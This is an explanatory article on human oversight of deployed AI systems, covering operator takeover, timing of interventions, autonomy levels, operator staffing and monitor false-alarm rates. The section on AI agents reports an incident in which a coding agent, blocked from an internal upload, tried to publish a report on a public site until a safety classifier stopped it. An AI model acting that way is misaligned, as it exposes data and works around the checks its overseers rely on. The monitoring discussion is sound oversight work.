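# Human control of deployed AI systems: when operators must intervene and how they take over

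## What does it mean to take over from a deployed AI system?

Human control of a deployed AI system means that people watch the system while it works and can correct it, stop it or do its job themselves. Self-driving cars, delivery robots, hospital software and trading programs all run under some form of this control. So do many AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps using software tools or machines. The people involved range from a driver with a foot near the brake to a bank committee that meets monthly.

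A delivery robot, for example, may be carrying groceries along a pavement when it reaches a trench that workers opened that morning. No sign or map marks the trench. The robot's software looks for another route and finds none, so the robot stops and alerts a control room. A person there sees a gap beside the trench on the camera feed, draws a path through it on a map and lets the robot continue. This is an ordinary event in the business. *Navigating the Last Mile* (2025), a study based on interviews with 15 industry professionals from five countries, reports that a blocked robot recalculates its route and alerts a remote operation centre if that fails.

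The person in the control room is the **operator**, someone responsible for watching a deployed AI system and acting on it while it runs. The alert is a **control signal**, which is a measurement, alert or request from the system that calls for a person's decision. The map on which the operator draws a path is a **lever**, a technical way to intervene. Standing still is the robot's **fallback**, what a system does when it cannot continue and no person has yet taken over.

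Standing still works well as a fallback on a wide pavement but badly in the middle of a road. One interviewee in *Navigating the Last Mile* described a robot that gets stuck while crossing a street and stops all the traffic. A fallback can also stop working when the system is put to a different use. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) give the example of a car that pulls to the side and awaits instructions. This relies on someone in the car noticing a fault, and there is no longer anyone in the car to do so if the operating company switches it from carrying passengers to carrying parcels.

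The operator at the trench intervened without taking over. An **intervention** is any human action that changes, corrects, pauses or stops what a running system does. A **takeover** is an intervention in which a person assumes the task the system was doing. When an operator sends a "go" command or draws a path, the robot still drives itself. If that fails, the operator takes over by steering the robot directly with a joystick or keyboard. If the robot has tipped over or its battery is flat, a field team has to go out to it. Most interviewees preferred sending such commands to driving remotely, which costs more and needs a fast, steady video link.

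Operators sometimes have to take over from a system that is working properly. In some places, the rules don't allow a robot to cross a road by itself, so an operator has to take control at the kerb and bring it across.

### Oversight and its three aims

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Oversight consists of monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means continually checking the system's behaviour and outputs against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Intervention is what people do when monitoring reveals a risk, such as correcting an output, halting a process, passing a decision upwards or retraining the system.

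Oversight has to be set up deliberately. Someone must hold the role, be trained for it and have a place in the organisation. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that neither would take responsibility.

They describe three aims for oversight, each more demanding than the last. The first is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The robot at the trench comes close to this. The operator has to understand the scene well enough to act safely, but already knows from the alert which robot has a problem.

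Error detection is harder because there is often no alert. Suppose a program checks head scans for bleeding and marks a scan as clear when it isn't. The radiologist has to find the bleed the program missed and decide to overrule it. This can work only if the error is visible to someone with the radiologist's training and the radiologist has time to look.

The most demanding aim is synergy, where the person overrides the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone. By this standard, a needless or mistaken intervention is also a failure. On 24 March 2026, a Coco Robotics robot crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago. *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), published by GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, reports the company's explanation that dull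 light had made the glass difficult for the sensors to detect, and that a remote operator had chosen to steer around one of the shelter's posts by going through the shelter. A company's account of its own accident deserves some caution, but if it is right, the operator's intervention helped to cause the crash.

The framework is a proposal from specialists in computing, psychology, law and philosophy. They tried it on four cases (hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis) and found that it revealed unclear roles and hidden dependencies. They did not measure whether oversight organised this way prevents more harm.

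### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight, two words that are often used interchangeably in laws and company policies. They define control, following research on company boards, as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". People exercise it before or during operation to prevent a failure. Oversight may consist only of watching, and much of it happens afterwards, through audits, appeals or accident reports. A bank that discovers a fraudulent payment and reverses it has used oversight to repair the damage, but it did not stop the payment from going out. To prevent a failure, oversight always needs control. For example, someone who hears an alarm must also be able to stop or change what the system is doing.

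Gaube and colleagues treat the power to intervene as part of oversight, while for Manheim and Homewood a person can perform oversight without having any power over the system. Under either usage, the practical question is whether a particular person can change what the system does. In some delivery-robot control rooms, that depends on the person's role. One interviewee in *Navigating the Last Mile* described an observer who watches the robots but cannot act on them, an operator above the observer, and a shift manager. Splitting the work this way reduces how much each person has to monitor, but an incident may have to pass through several people before anyone moves the robot. The study could not establish which arrangement works better.

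A person is said to be **in the loop** when the system cannot complete an action until that person does their part, such as approving it. A person is **on the loop** when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. For example, an operator is in the loop when a robot waits at a junction for their "go" command, and on the loop when they watch the robot's video as it rolls along a pavement by itself.

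You cannot tell from either phrase how much control the person really has. Manheim and Homewood warn that some automated processes include a human only to tick a box and were not built to respect that human's judgement. Live supervision works only if the person understands the system and can intervene before the harm appears. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for that. Supervising a language model that edits complex software is hard mainly because even the developers who work on the software very often do not understand what a change will affect. Watching the edits as they happen therefore achieves little.

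### Supervisory control and the ironies of automation

These arrangements are much older than today's AI. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance, paying particular attention to **supervisory control**, in which a machine makes its own decisions for short periods and under restricted conditions. A person monitors the machine from elsewhere and occasionally reprograms it or operates it directly. The control room of a delivery-robot company works almost exactly this way.

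Five years later, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) set out what is wrong with relying on such a person. The paper is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argues that designers may regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as possible, which leaves the operator with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. The remaining tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and they include dealing with abnormal conditions for which nobody wrote a procedure.

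Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may control a plant like a beginner. Experienced operators change a plant's output smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and correct, so that the output swings around the target. The loss of skill shows when somebody has to take over, because something is probably wrong with the process by then and the job calls for more skill than usual.

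The operator also lacks a current understanding of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has just been called to the controls by an alarm does not have that time. Watching more closely does little to help, because even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms therefore have to monitor the process, and someone has to notice when the alarms fail.

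Bainbridge drew on earlier research into plant operators and attention, and ran no experiment of her own for the paper. She noted that the problem is smaller where alarms are frequent, because operators get plenty of practice in their normal work. Her argument therefore applies most to systems that rarely need help. The owner of a car that needs rescuing once a year, for example, gets far less practice than a control-room worker who answers robot alerts all day. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Her suggestions included a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible.

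### The timing condition

Bainbridge also saw that whether a person can be the safeguard depends on how fast a failure develops. A manual shutdown is usable if the plant can safely keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Only a reliable automatic response can handle a failure that develops within a few seconds and without warning. She wrote that nobody should build the process if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

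The same idea can be put as a sum:

**time to detect + time to understand + time to get authority + time to act < time to harm**

**Time to harm** is the time between the first sign of a fault and damage that can no longer be prevented. Detection ends when a person notices the sign. Understanding can take longer than people expect. One remote operations professional in *Navigating the Last Mile* pointed out that gaining control of a robot did not mean understanding its situation, and another described the effort of switching from one robot to the next with no continuity between them. The time needed to take over also includes getting authority, because an operator may lack permission or access to act, which Gaube and colleagues count among the preconditions for intervening. Acting lasts until the intervention takes effect.

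The figures below are invented to show how the sum works. Experiments have to supply the real ones.

| Step | Driver in the car | Remote operator of the car | Lender with a loan-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 1 s | 1 s | 4 weeks |
| Understand | 3 s | 3 s | 3 weeks |
| Get authority | 0 s | 2 s | 4 weeks |
| Act | 1 s | 1 s | 2 weeks |
| **Total** | **5 s** | **7 s** | **13 weeks** |
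| **Time to harm** | **5.5 s** | **5.5 s** | **12 weeks** |

The car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when a warning appears, and a barrier blocks the lane 240 metres ahead. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 75 metres to stop, so someone must start braking within the first 165 metres, or 5.5 seconds. The driver starts braking after 5 seconds and stops 15 metres short of the barrier. The remote operator needs two more seconds to obtain control of the car, starts braking 30 metres from the barrier and hits it at about 84 km/h.

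Slowing the car would fix this design, though a better operator might not. At half the speed, the time to harm rises to nearly 15 seconds, which gives the remote operator more than enough time to intervene. Serve Robotics made a similar change after one of its robots went through the glass of another Chicago bus shelter two days before the Coco crash. The company updated its software so that its robots slow down around bus shelters, according to the GRASP Lab article.

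A loan-scoring model estimates how likely applicants are to repay. When a new kind of customer starts to apply, the model overestimates their chances of repaying, and the lender signs 50 extra bad loans a week. The lender can absorb 600, so the time to harm is 12 weeks. The problem first appears in a monthly report, after four weeks. Analysts then need three weeks to find the cause, the credit committee doesn't meet for another four, and the correction takes two. Each step takes a normal amount of time for an office, but by the end the lender has signed 650 bad loans. If the committee had given one credit officer standing permission to act, the process would have taken nine weeks and the lender would have signed 450.

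Gaube and colleagues call this slower work systemic oversight. People study results in bulk, often over days or weeks, and then recalibrate or retrain the system. This suits harms that build up, but it does little for an applicant whom the same model wrongly refuses, because the applicant is harmed as soon as the refusal letter arrives. One system can therefore meet the timing condition for the lender's losses but not for the applicant, who needs a person to check the refusal before it goes out or a quick way to have it reversed.

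## How much human intervention does a system need?

Many systems, like the lender's loan-scoring model, need more than one kind of human attention. This attention can range from occasionally checking the records to scrapping the system.

Periodic checks are the lightest kind of intervention. Some people with type 1 diabetes wear a system that measures their blood glucose and adjusts an insulin pump, and a clinician may review its records once a quarter. A system may also need a person to answer its requests, as when an AI agent compiling a report reaches a login page and asks its user for a password. Approving or correcting each action takes more of a person's time. A purchasing clerk, for example, looks at every order a warehouse program proposes and adjusts the quantity before the order goes out. Sometimes a person takes over temporarily, as when a driver steers past a construction site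 and then lets the car drive again.

Changing a system's settings or permissions affects more than the current action. A plant operator who gets too many false warnings about a pump can raise the level of pressure fluctuation at which the monitoring program reports a fault. The most extensive intervention is a change of approach, which means using another method, retraining the model or withdrawing it. A hospital's clinical lead might suspend a scan-reading program for the conditions it keeps getting wrong.

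This order is based on how much of the system's behaviour the person determines, not on how hard the person works. The clinician's quarterly review, for example, may well take longer than the drive past the construction site.

### Herrmann's taxonomy and the oversight layers

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) ranks interventions by mental effort instead. Herrmann separates continuous control, such as driving a car or heating a house, from case-by-case decisions, such as reordering goods or handling insurance claims. This matters because a car keeps moving while its driver thinks, whereas an order can usually wait until a clerk decides.

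Each type has six levels:

| Level | Continuous control | Case-by-case decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause automatic parking until some children have passed | Delay one order until a storm is over |
| 2 | Steer the car past a construction site | Change one order to meet an emergency |
| 3 | Lower the car's speed on a scenic road | Change the rule that gives certain goods priority |
| 4 | Raise an alarm threshold to see whether the alarm was needed | Avoid one route to see whether deliveries get faster |
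| 5 | Reduce garden watering for the coming days | Delay certain types of order until a supplier updates its warranties |
| 6 | Delay several household appliances until the sun is out | Hold an order for a court ruling although other deliveries depend on it |

Higher levels require more planning. Someone who pauses automated parking only has to decide when it should resume, while someone who reschedules several appliances has to anticipate how they affect one another. Herrmann derived this ranking from a psychological theory of how people plan actions and did not test it on users. The ranking is a doubtful guide to difficulty under time pressure. For example, it places rescheduling the garden watering at level 5 and grabbing the wheel in an emergency at level 2, though few people would find the watering harder.

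Herrmann counts only temporary changes as interventions. After a set time or event, the system returns to its normal behaviour. Herrmann requires this because some truck drivers switch off an emergency brake assistant that reacts to cars joining the motorway, and then forget to switch it on again. The taxonomy excludes both permanent changes, which Herrmann calls reconfiguration, and periodic checks that change nothing.

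Gaube and colleagues do include permanent changes, because they sort oversight into layers by what people monitor and why. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects the report on one patient's scan. In the systemic layer, senior radiologists and safety staff look for patterns across many scans, and may retrain the model or the staff, or change the order in which people read scans. In a third layer, compliance, people enforce laws and contracts. For example, a hospital compliance officer might read patient reports and then require that the model be retrained.

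Most of Herrmann's interventions belong to the real-time layer, and reconfiguration usually belongs to the other two. The layers help an organisation see who should act on a problem. For example, a radiologist who cannot fix a fault can pass it to the systemic layer. But a hospital could assign people to all three layers and still not know how many minutes of a radiologist's day the program will take up.

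### Levels for cars and for AI agents

The best-known scale is J3016, a standard from the engineering organisation SAE International that defines six levels of driving automation. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, perhaps with the help of warnings. At Level 1 the car controls either its steering or its speed, and at Level 2 it controls both, but the driver must supervise throughout. A Level 3 car drives itself within its **operating limits**, the conditions for which it was designed and tested, and a person must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car, within its limits, can bring itself to a safe state without a person taking over. A Level 5 car has no operating limits beyond those of a human driver. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) places these levels in a tradition that began with a ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank's work on undersea vehicles.

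The SAE levels specify whether someone must be ready to drive, but not how often a car needs help. A robotaxi that needs help from its control room every ten minutes and one that needs it once a month can both be Level 4, but a company running a fleet of the first kind would need a far larger control room.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. "Operator" here means a user who directs all the work, which is narrower than the usual meaning. The paper illustrates the levels with one agent and one request, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

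At level 1, the user plans and carries out the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises documents on request. At level 2, the user and agent divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3, the agent does the research itself but consults the user about its plan and sources. At level 4, the agent consults the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password or is about to do something consequential. At level 5, the user can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

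Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, whatever its capability, so even a very capable agent can be required to ask before every step. They also distinguish autonomy from the tools an agent has. An agent that can use only a calculator may run all day without supervision yet be able to do little harm, while one with many tools may stop regularly for instructions. Assessing an agent therefore requires knowing both its level of autonomy and what it can access.

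On this scale, the user also loses ways to intervene as the agent consults them less, though a designer could set the two separately. At level 3, the user may only be able to pause the agent and request changes, not take over directly. But a control room can leave a delivery robot alone all day and still be able to drive it with a joystick. An organisation that wants fewer interruptions should check that it isn't also giving up the ability to take over.

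The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one from 2023 by Morris and colleagues. On that scale, the AI is a "collaborator" at level 3, while on Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is a collaborator at level 2. Another scale in the comparison counts tasks, so a system that can do a single automated task is at level 1 regardless of what its user has to do.

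The kinds of intervention from the start of this section fit the three broader schemes as follows:

| Human involvement | Herrmann | Gaube and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic checks | Not an intervention | Systemic or compliance | Observer |
| Answers on request | No separate level | Real-time | Consultant or approver |
| Approval or correction of each action | Levels 1–2, case decisions | Real-time | Operator |
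| Temporary takeover | Level 2, continuous control | Real-time | Collaborator |
| Changed settings or permissions | Levels 3–6, if temporary | Real-time or systemic | No separate role |
| Change of approach | Outside the taxonomy | Systemic or compliance | Outside the scale |

### What should decide the level

How closely people need to be involved depends most on five properties of the task: how severe an error would be, whether anyone can reverse it, how fast it does damage, how often errors occur and how unfamiliar the cases are.

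Severity comes first because it determines how much the other properties matter. Feng and colleagues recommend their level 1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 for work with many small decisions where a mistake does little harm. Reversibility affects whether a person should act before or after the system does. A clerk can correct a misfiled document the next day, but a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover, so it needs an **approval gate**, where the system holds an action until a person allows or rejects it. Feng and colleagues see a possible case for level 5 agents in a closed simulation, where mistakes cannot affect the outside world.

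When a system can cause harm faster than a person can respond, the options are approval beforehand or an automatic safeguard.

The error rate matters because checking takes time. Suppose a check takes one minute. If the system is wrong once in 20 cases, a reviewer who misses nothing finds an error about every 20 minutes. If it is wrong once in 1,000 cases, finding an error takes nearly 17 hours, and a reviewer's attention will drift long before then. When errors are rare, it usually makes more sense to check only the cases where a mistake would be serious. People can also introduce errors. Feng and colleagues note that users may spoil a good result when the material is too complex for them to follow.

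An error rate applies only to cases like those it was measured on. **Distribution shift**, a difference between the cases a system meets in use and those it was trained or tested on, can make a low error rate meaningless. This is a reason to supervise a new system closely at first and relax later. Herrmann points out that programs for predicting machine failures often give many false alarms when a factory first introduces them, so somebody should check whether a pump is really failing before ordering a replacement.

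The appendices to Gaube and colleagues' framework describe two medical systems that show that these properties don't always occur together. One is the insulin system, and the other is a program that checks head scans for bleeding, moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's list, and can draft the report.

| | Insulin system | Head-scan program |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Too much insulin can cause seizures or unconsciousness | A missed bleed can delay vital treatment |
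| Reversibility | Nobody can take insulin back out, though sugar can counter it | The radiologist can change a draft, but cannot recover lost time |
| Speed | The pump adjusts doses day and night | The radiologist reads the scan before signing the report |
| Sources of error | Faulty sensor readings, lost connections | Blurred scans, changes left by surgery |
| Unfamiliar cases | Illness or exercise the system has no record of | A new scanner or group of patients |

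Errors in either system can be very serious, but the right level of intervention differs. If users had to approve every adjustment of their background insulin, the pump would wake them all night, so it makes these adjustments itself and sounds an alarm when glucose is heading out of range. A radiologist can read every scan and correct every report because each scan is a separate case with a natural stopping point.

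Each system also combines several levels. The insulin user still has to enter meal information and start the mealtime dose, because the pump cannot detect that someone is about to eat. The scan program reorders the radiologist's list before anyone looks at the scans. If it misses a bleed, the patient may wait behind less urgent cases, and the radiologist's approval of the final report does not undo that delay. It makes more sense to choose a level for each function than for the whole product.

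Feng and colleagues suggest a way to measure the minimum human involvement an agent needs. A developer first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a person gives simple approvals in the next round, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches the target. They report no results from this test, which would also treat all failures alike. An agent that succeeds on 95% of tasks might fail harmlessly on the rest, or it might delete a customer's files, so the result can only be a lower limit on how much involvement the agent needs.

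### When routine correction calls for a bigger change

Herrmann argues that intervention should be exceptional. If users have to monitor a system in detail and correct it repeatedly, the organisation should reconfigure or replace the system. Herrmann's simplest example is an office coffee machine. Someone who wants a larger cup can turn a knob to add water for that cup alone, but if almost everyone does this, the preset amount is wrong.

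The argument works well for coffee, where the cause is obvious and a mistaken change does no harm. It is harder to apply to Herrmann's other main example, the truck brake assistant. If drivers suspend it at every motorway entrance, Herrmann suggests that the system could use location data to suspend itself there and warn the driver. That would spare drivers a lot of unwanted braking, but it would also remove the protection for every truck at every entrance, even when a joining car stops suddenly. The drivers' corrections are evidence that the assistant often brakes needlessly, but they can't be used to estimate how often it prevents a crash. Someone would need to find that out before making the change permanent.

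People sometimes intervene routinely for reasons other than correcting the system. Delivery robots may need a person at each road crossing because the rules require one, and retraining wouldn't change that. Insulin users enter their meals because they are the source of that information. Routine help can also improve a system while taking little human time. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), which describes a method for teaching robots difficult handling tasks, a person had to help for 21 to 45 seconds over 17 to 41 minutes of robot operation, so replacing the robot to save that time would make little sense.

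Reconfiguration has drawbacks too. Gaube and colleagues report that changes to air traffic control systems often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use them, and controllers must keep correcting the old version in the meantime. Bainbridge's argument about practice also applies, since removing the easy interventions leaves operators less prepared for the hard ones.

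So Herrmann's rule needs a condition. When people keep making the same correction, an organisation should change the system if the change could remove the cause and carries less risk than continuing to correct. Herrmann supports the rule with examples and reasoning, and acknowledges that nobody has yet built the complete interface needed to test the approach.

The total number of corrections is a poor guide to whether this condition holds. Suppose staff correct 60 of the 2,000 orders a warehouse program makes each week. If the corrections are scattered across all suppliers, they may reflect one-off events such as storms and strikes. But if 45 of the 60 concern a single supplier that receives only 100 orders, staff are changing 45% of that supplier's orders and less than 1% of the rest. This suggests a specific fault, such as an outdated delivery time, which a small reconfiguration can fix.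 If the corrections continue afterwards, or the fix causes new ones elsewhere, the fault probably lies in the method itself.

To see such a pattern, staff have to record why they intervened as well as how often. Herrmann recommends that they leave a comment each time. Even then, a low number of interventions doesn't prove that the system works well, because people may be approving outputs without reading them or working around the program without telling anyone.

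The right change also depends on where the fault lies. If a car keeps parking on the unprotected soil around a tree, its camera may be dirty, its software may misread the image, or it may have no instruction to avoid such places. Cleaning the camera would fix only the first problem. If the car has no sensor that can detect the soil, adjusting the software's thresholds will not help.

Operators can test a proposed setting on old cases before making it permanent. In Herrmann's pump example, the plant operator checks whether the program would still have reported past failures at the higher threshold. If every threshold that stops the false alarms also misses real failures, the plant needs a better sensor or another method. Where an error could kill someone, waiting for a pattern would be reckless, and a single near miss may be enough to suspend the system while people investigate.

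### How many systems one operator can supervise

The need for intervention also determines how many operators a fleet requires. **Fan-out** is the number of systems one operator can supervise without leaving any of them waiting. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) derives it from how long a robot can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level and how much effort each intervention takes, which in practice is treated as the time spent on it.

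Suppose a robot runs unattended for a time *U* and then needs an operator for a time *I*. One cycle lasts *U* + *I*, and the robot takes up the fraction *I* / (*U* + *I*) of the operator's time. The operator can supervise robots until these fractions add up to 1, so the greatest possible number is (*U* + *I*) / *I*. This simplifies to:

**fan-out = (time unattended / time per intervention) + 1**

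The "+ 1" is the robot the operator is helping at that moment, while the others run by themselves.

If each robot runs for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help, one operator can handle 27/3 + 1 = 10 robots, a fan-out of 10. A fleet of 50 robots then needs five operators, who will have no slack. If snow cuts the unattended time to 4.5 minutes, fan-out falls to 2.5 and the same fleet needs 20 operators, even though helping a robot takes no longer.

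*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) uses a slightly different formula, dividing the time a robot is active by the time per intervention. If the robots stand still while they receive help, this gives 9 instead of 10 in the first example. The two results are compatible because the operator has ten robots, nine of which are moving at any time.

Olsen and Wood also found that estimates of unattended time can be too high. They had measured how long simulated robots could run before getting stuck, but users stepped in earlier because they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot to get past an obstacle. The time per intervention also grows with the fleet, because operators take longer to choose which robot to help and to remember what it was doing, before they work out a solution and give the command. If interventions in the first example take 4 minutes instead of 3, fan-out falls to 7.75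 and the fleet needs seven operators.

Published estimates for robots and drones are similar. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one person could command eight to twelve robots. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality system for supervising drones, found that an episode of manual control took about 38 seconds and replanning a route took about 51. A drone needed some kind of attention every 263 seconds on average. About half of these interactions were brief take-offs, so the figures imply a fan-out of around ten.

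### Why averages are not enough

If one operator runs as many robots as the fan-out formula allows, some robots will have to wait unless they need help in perfect rotation. In practice, several will need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* estimates that ten of its robots would occupy one operator for only 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times".

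The effect is large even when the robots have nothing to do with one another. Take the 50 robots with 27 minutes unattended and 3 minutes of help, and let both times vary randomly around those averages. A standard queueing calculation then gives these waits:

| Operators | Average wait for help |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 minutes |
| 6 | 51 seconds |
| 8 | 6 seconds |

With five operators, at least one robot is waiting about 70% of the time. With eight, roughly one request in eight has to wait, for about 50 seconds on average. A shared control room is therefore suitable only for systems that can wait safely, such as a robot standing on a pavement, and not for a remotely operated car approaching a barrier at speed.

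Demand for operators may also vary over the day. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that truck trips, and so the need for remote drivers, were spread unevenly over working hours. The best ratio of drivers to trucks depended on the size of the fleet, its operating hours and how long a truck could acceptably wait. A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo suggests that people supervising robots may also be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity.

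Waits are much longer when a shared cause stops many robots than when a few happen to stop together by chance. A large power cut, like the one in San Francisco in 2025, can affect many driverless cars at once. If 30 of the 50 robots stop together and each needs 3 minutes of help, the last ones will wait 15 minutes for one of five operators. Eight operators would cut that wait to 9 minutes, a much smaller improvement than they make on an ordinary day.

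Call centres estimate their staffing with a formula called Erlang C, which uses the number and length of calls and assumes that callers ring independently. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes the formula's use in research on remote driving, and argues that remote staff could not rescue all the vehicles in an emergency affecting a large area. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models requests that arrive together, using data on New York taxis and on test cars from Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-car company. For a fleet of 1,000 taxis, even batches of 500 requests required no more than one operator per vehicle, though a company that hoped to employ one for every ten vehicles could still need far more than it planned.

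A single command can sometimes deal with many requests. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* notes that sending one order to a group of robots greatly reduces the operator's time per robot. An operator may be able to restart 30 delivery robots together if they all stopped because of the same faulty map update, but someone has to look at each one if a power cut has left them at 30 different junctions.

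## Which measurements show that a person should step in?

One operator can look after ten robots only if something shows which of the ten needs attention. Without that, people tend to check everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three people had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student test answers, which left less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often checked every test anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

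Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong and steps in once there is enough evidence. Some cues come from the system, such as a low confidence score or a request for help. Others are measurements that people can take from outside the system, which remain useful when it gives no sign of a problem.

### Operating limits, rules and independent checks

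The most basic outside measurement is whether a system is still within its operating limits. For a delivery robot, that means recording the rain, the light, the robot's position and whether each sensor is sending a usable signal. The thresholds should come from testing. If a company has tested its robots in rain of up to 5 millimetres an hour, the alarm should sound somewhat below that, so that a robot can reach a safe place before the rain exceeds that limit. This measurement covers only the conditions somebody thought to list, so a robot can be in light rain on a mapped street with every sensor working and still fail to detect a glass bus shelter.

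A failing sensor needs its own alarm because it can disable other alarms. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm recorded over 31 days in five intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital. When the signal from a patient's heart electrodes became noisy, the bedside monitor displayed a silent text message. If the noise continued, the monitor sounded a warning and stopped checking for dangerous heart rhythms, so the absence of a rhythm alarm no longer indicated that the patient's heart rhythm was safe.

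Breaches of rules and physical limits are easier to measure. The threshold may come from a law, a machine's specifications or an organisation's own policy, but one number rarely suits every case. The San Francisco hospital's monitors sounded an alarm when a heart rate went above 130 beats a minute. One patient, whose long-standing irregular heartbeat averaged 130 to 135, set off 15,433 of these alarms in six days. Drew and colleagues point out that staff could have raised the limit to 150 for this patient. A system can also cause harm without breaking a rule, as when a purchasing program stays under its spending limit but orders the wrong part.

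An independent check measures the same thing in a different way. If heart electrodes show a deadly rhythm but a pressure sensor in the patient's artery shows a normal pulse, the alarm is false. In one such case, six of the seven electrode traces looked like a dangerous rhythm. The seventh showed a normal heartbeat, and the pressure in the artery had not changed. The researchers thought the patient was probably doing something like brushing their teeth.

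The threshold is how far, and for how long, the two measurements may differ before someone investigates. People can set it from the differences that occur when both are working. The check misses any error the two measurements share. In the same case, the monitor also showed 162 breaths a minute. This might have seemed to confirm an emergency, but the movement that disturbed the heart signal had also disturbed the breathing signal. Similarly, two AI models trained on the same data can give the same wrong answer.

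### Unusual behaviour by AI agents

Repeated failures, refused permissions, connections to unfamiliar servers and a sudden rise in spending can mean that an AI agent is stuck or doing something it should not. Operators usually set thresholds for these measurements based on the agent's record on similar work. If an agent normally spends between $2 and $5 on a task, someone should check on it when its spending reaches $20.

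Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a threshold of this kind in the company's coding agent. A separate AI model checks potentially risky actions before they run and blocks those it judges dangerous. The agent then looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the program stops the agent and alerts the user. A single block may be a false alarm, but a series suggests that the agent keeps trying to do something it isn't permitted to do. Anthropic does not explain why it chose three and 20.

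Counting failures does not help when the first unusual action is the harmful one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an incident inside the company where an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. One failure is well below any sensible limit, but the classifier blocked the public upload because it also checks each action separately. Unusual behaviour can also be harmless, since an agent given a new kind of task will contact new servers and may well spend more.

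### The arithmetic of alarms

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 95 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,900, which is 1,998. The monitor classifies 98% of all actions correctly, but only 4.5% of its 2,093 alarms are real, so whoever checks them will find about 21 false alarms for each real one.

This happens because harmful actions are rare. If 1,000 of the actions were harmful instead of 100, the same monitor would raise 2,930 alarms, and 32% of them would be real.

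Many monitors give each action a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Harmful actions tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups' scores overlap, so every threshold produces some errors. The table shows the effect of moving the threshold while keeping the same monitor. It assumes that each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, with averages 3.7 standard deviations apart, the separation that gives the 95% and 2% above.

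| Threshold | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 9,990 | 1% |
| Original | 95 | 5 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| High | 79 | 21 | 200 | 28% |
| Very high | 56 | 44 | 20 | 74% |

Choosing a row means weighing the harm from a missed action against the work of checking alarms. Going from the high threshold to the original one catches 16 more harmful actions and adds about 1,800 false alarms. If each check takes two minutes, every extra catch takes nearly four hours of work. That is little work to prevent the deletion of a customer database, but a lot to prevent a misnamed file. Going from the original threshold to the low one catches only four more harmful actions and adds about 2,000 false alarms for each.

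Hospital software produces similar figures. Hundreds of American hospitals use a program from the company Epic that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that the program's second version distinguished well between patients who developed sepsis and those who did not. It scored 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But at the threshold the study examined, 14.5% of the patients the program flagged developed sepsis. The program updates its estimate repeatedly during a stay, and when the researchers counted every prediction separately, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one.

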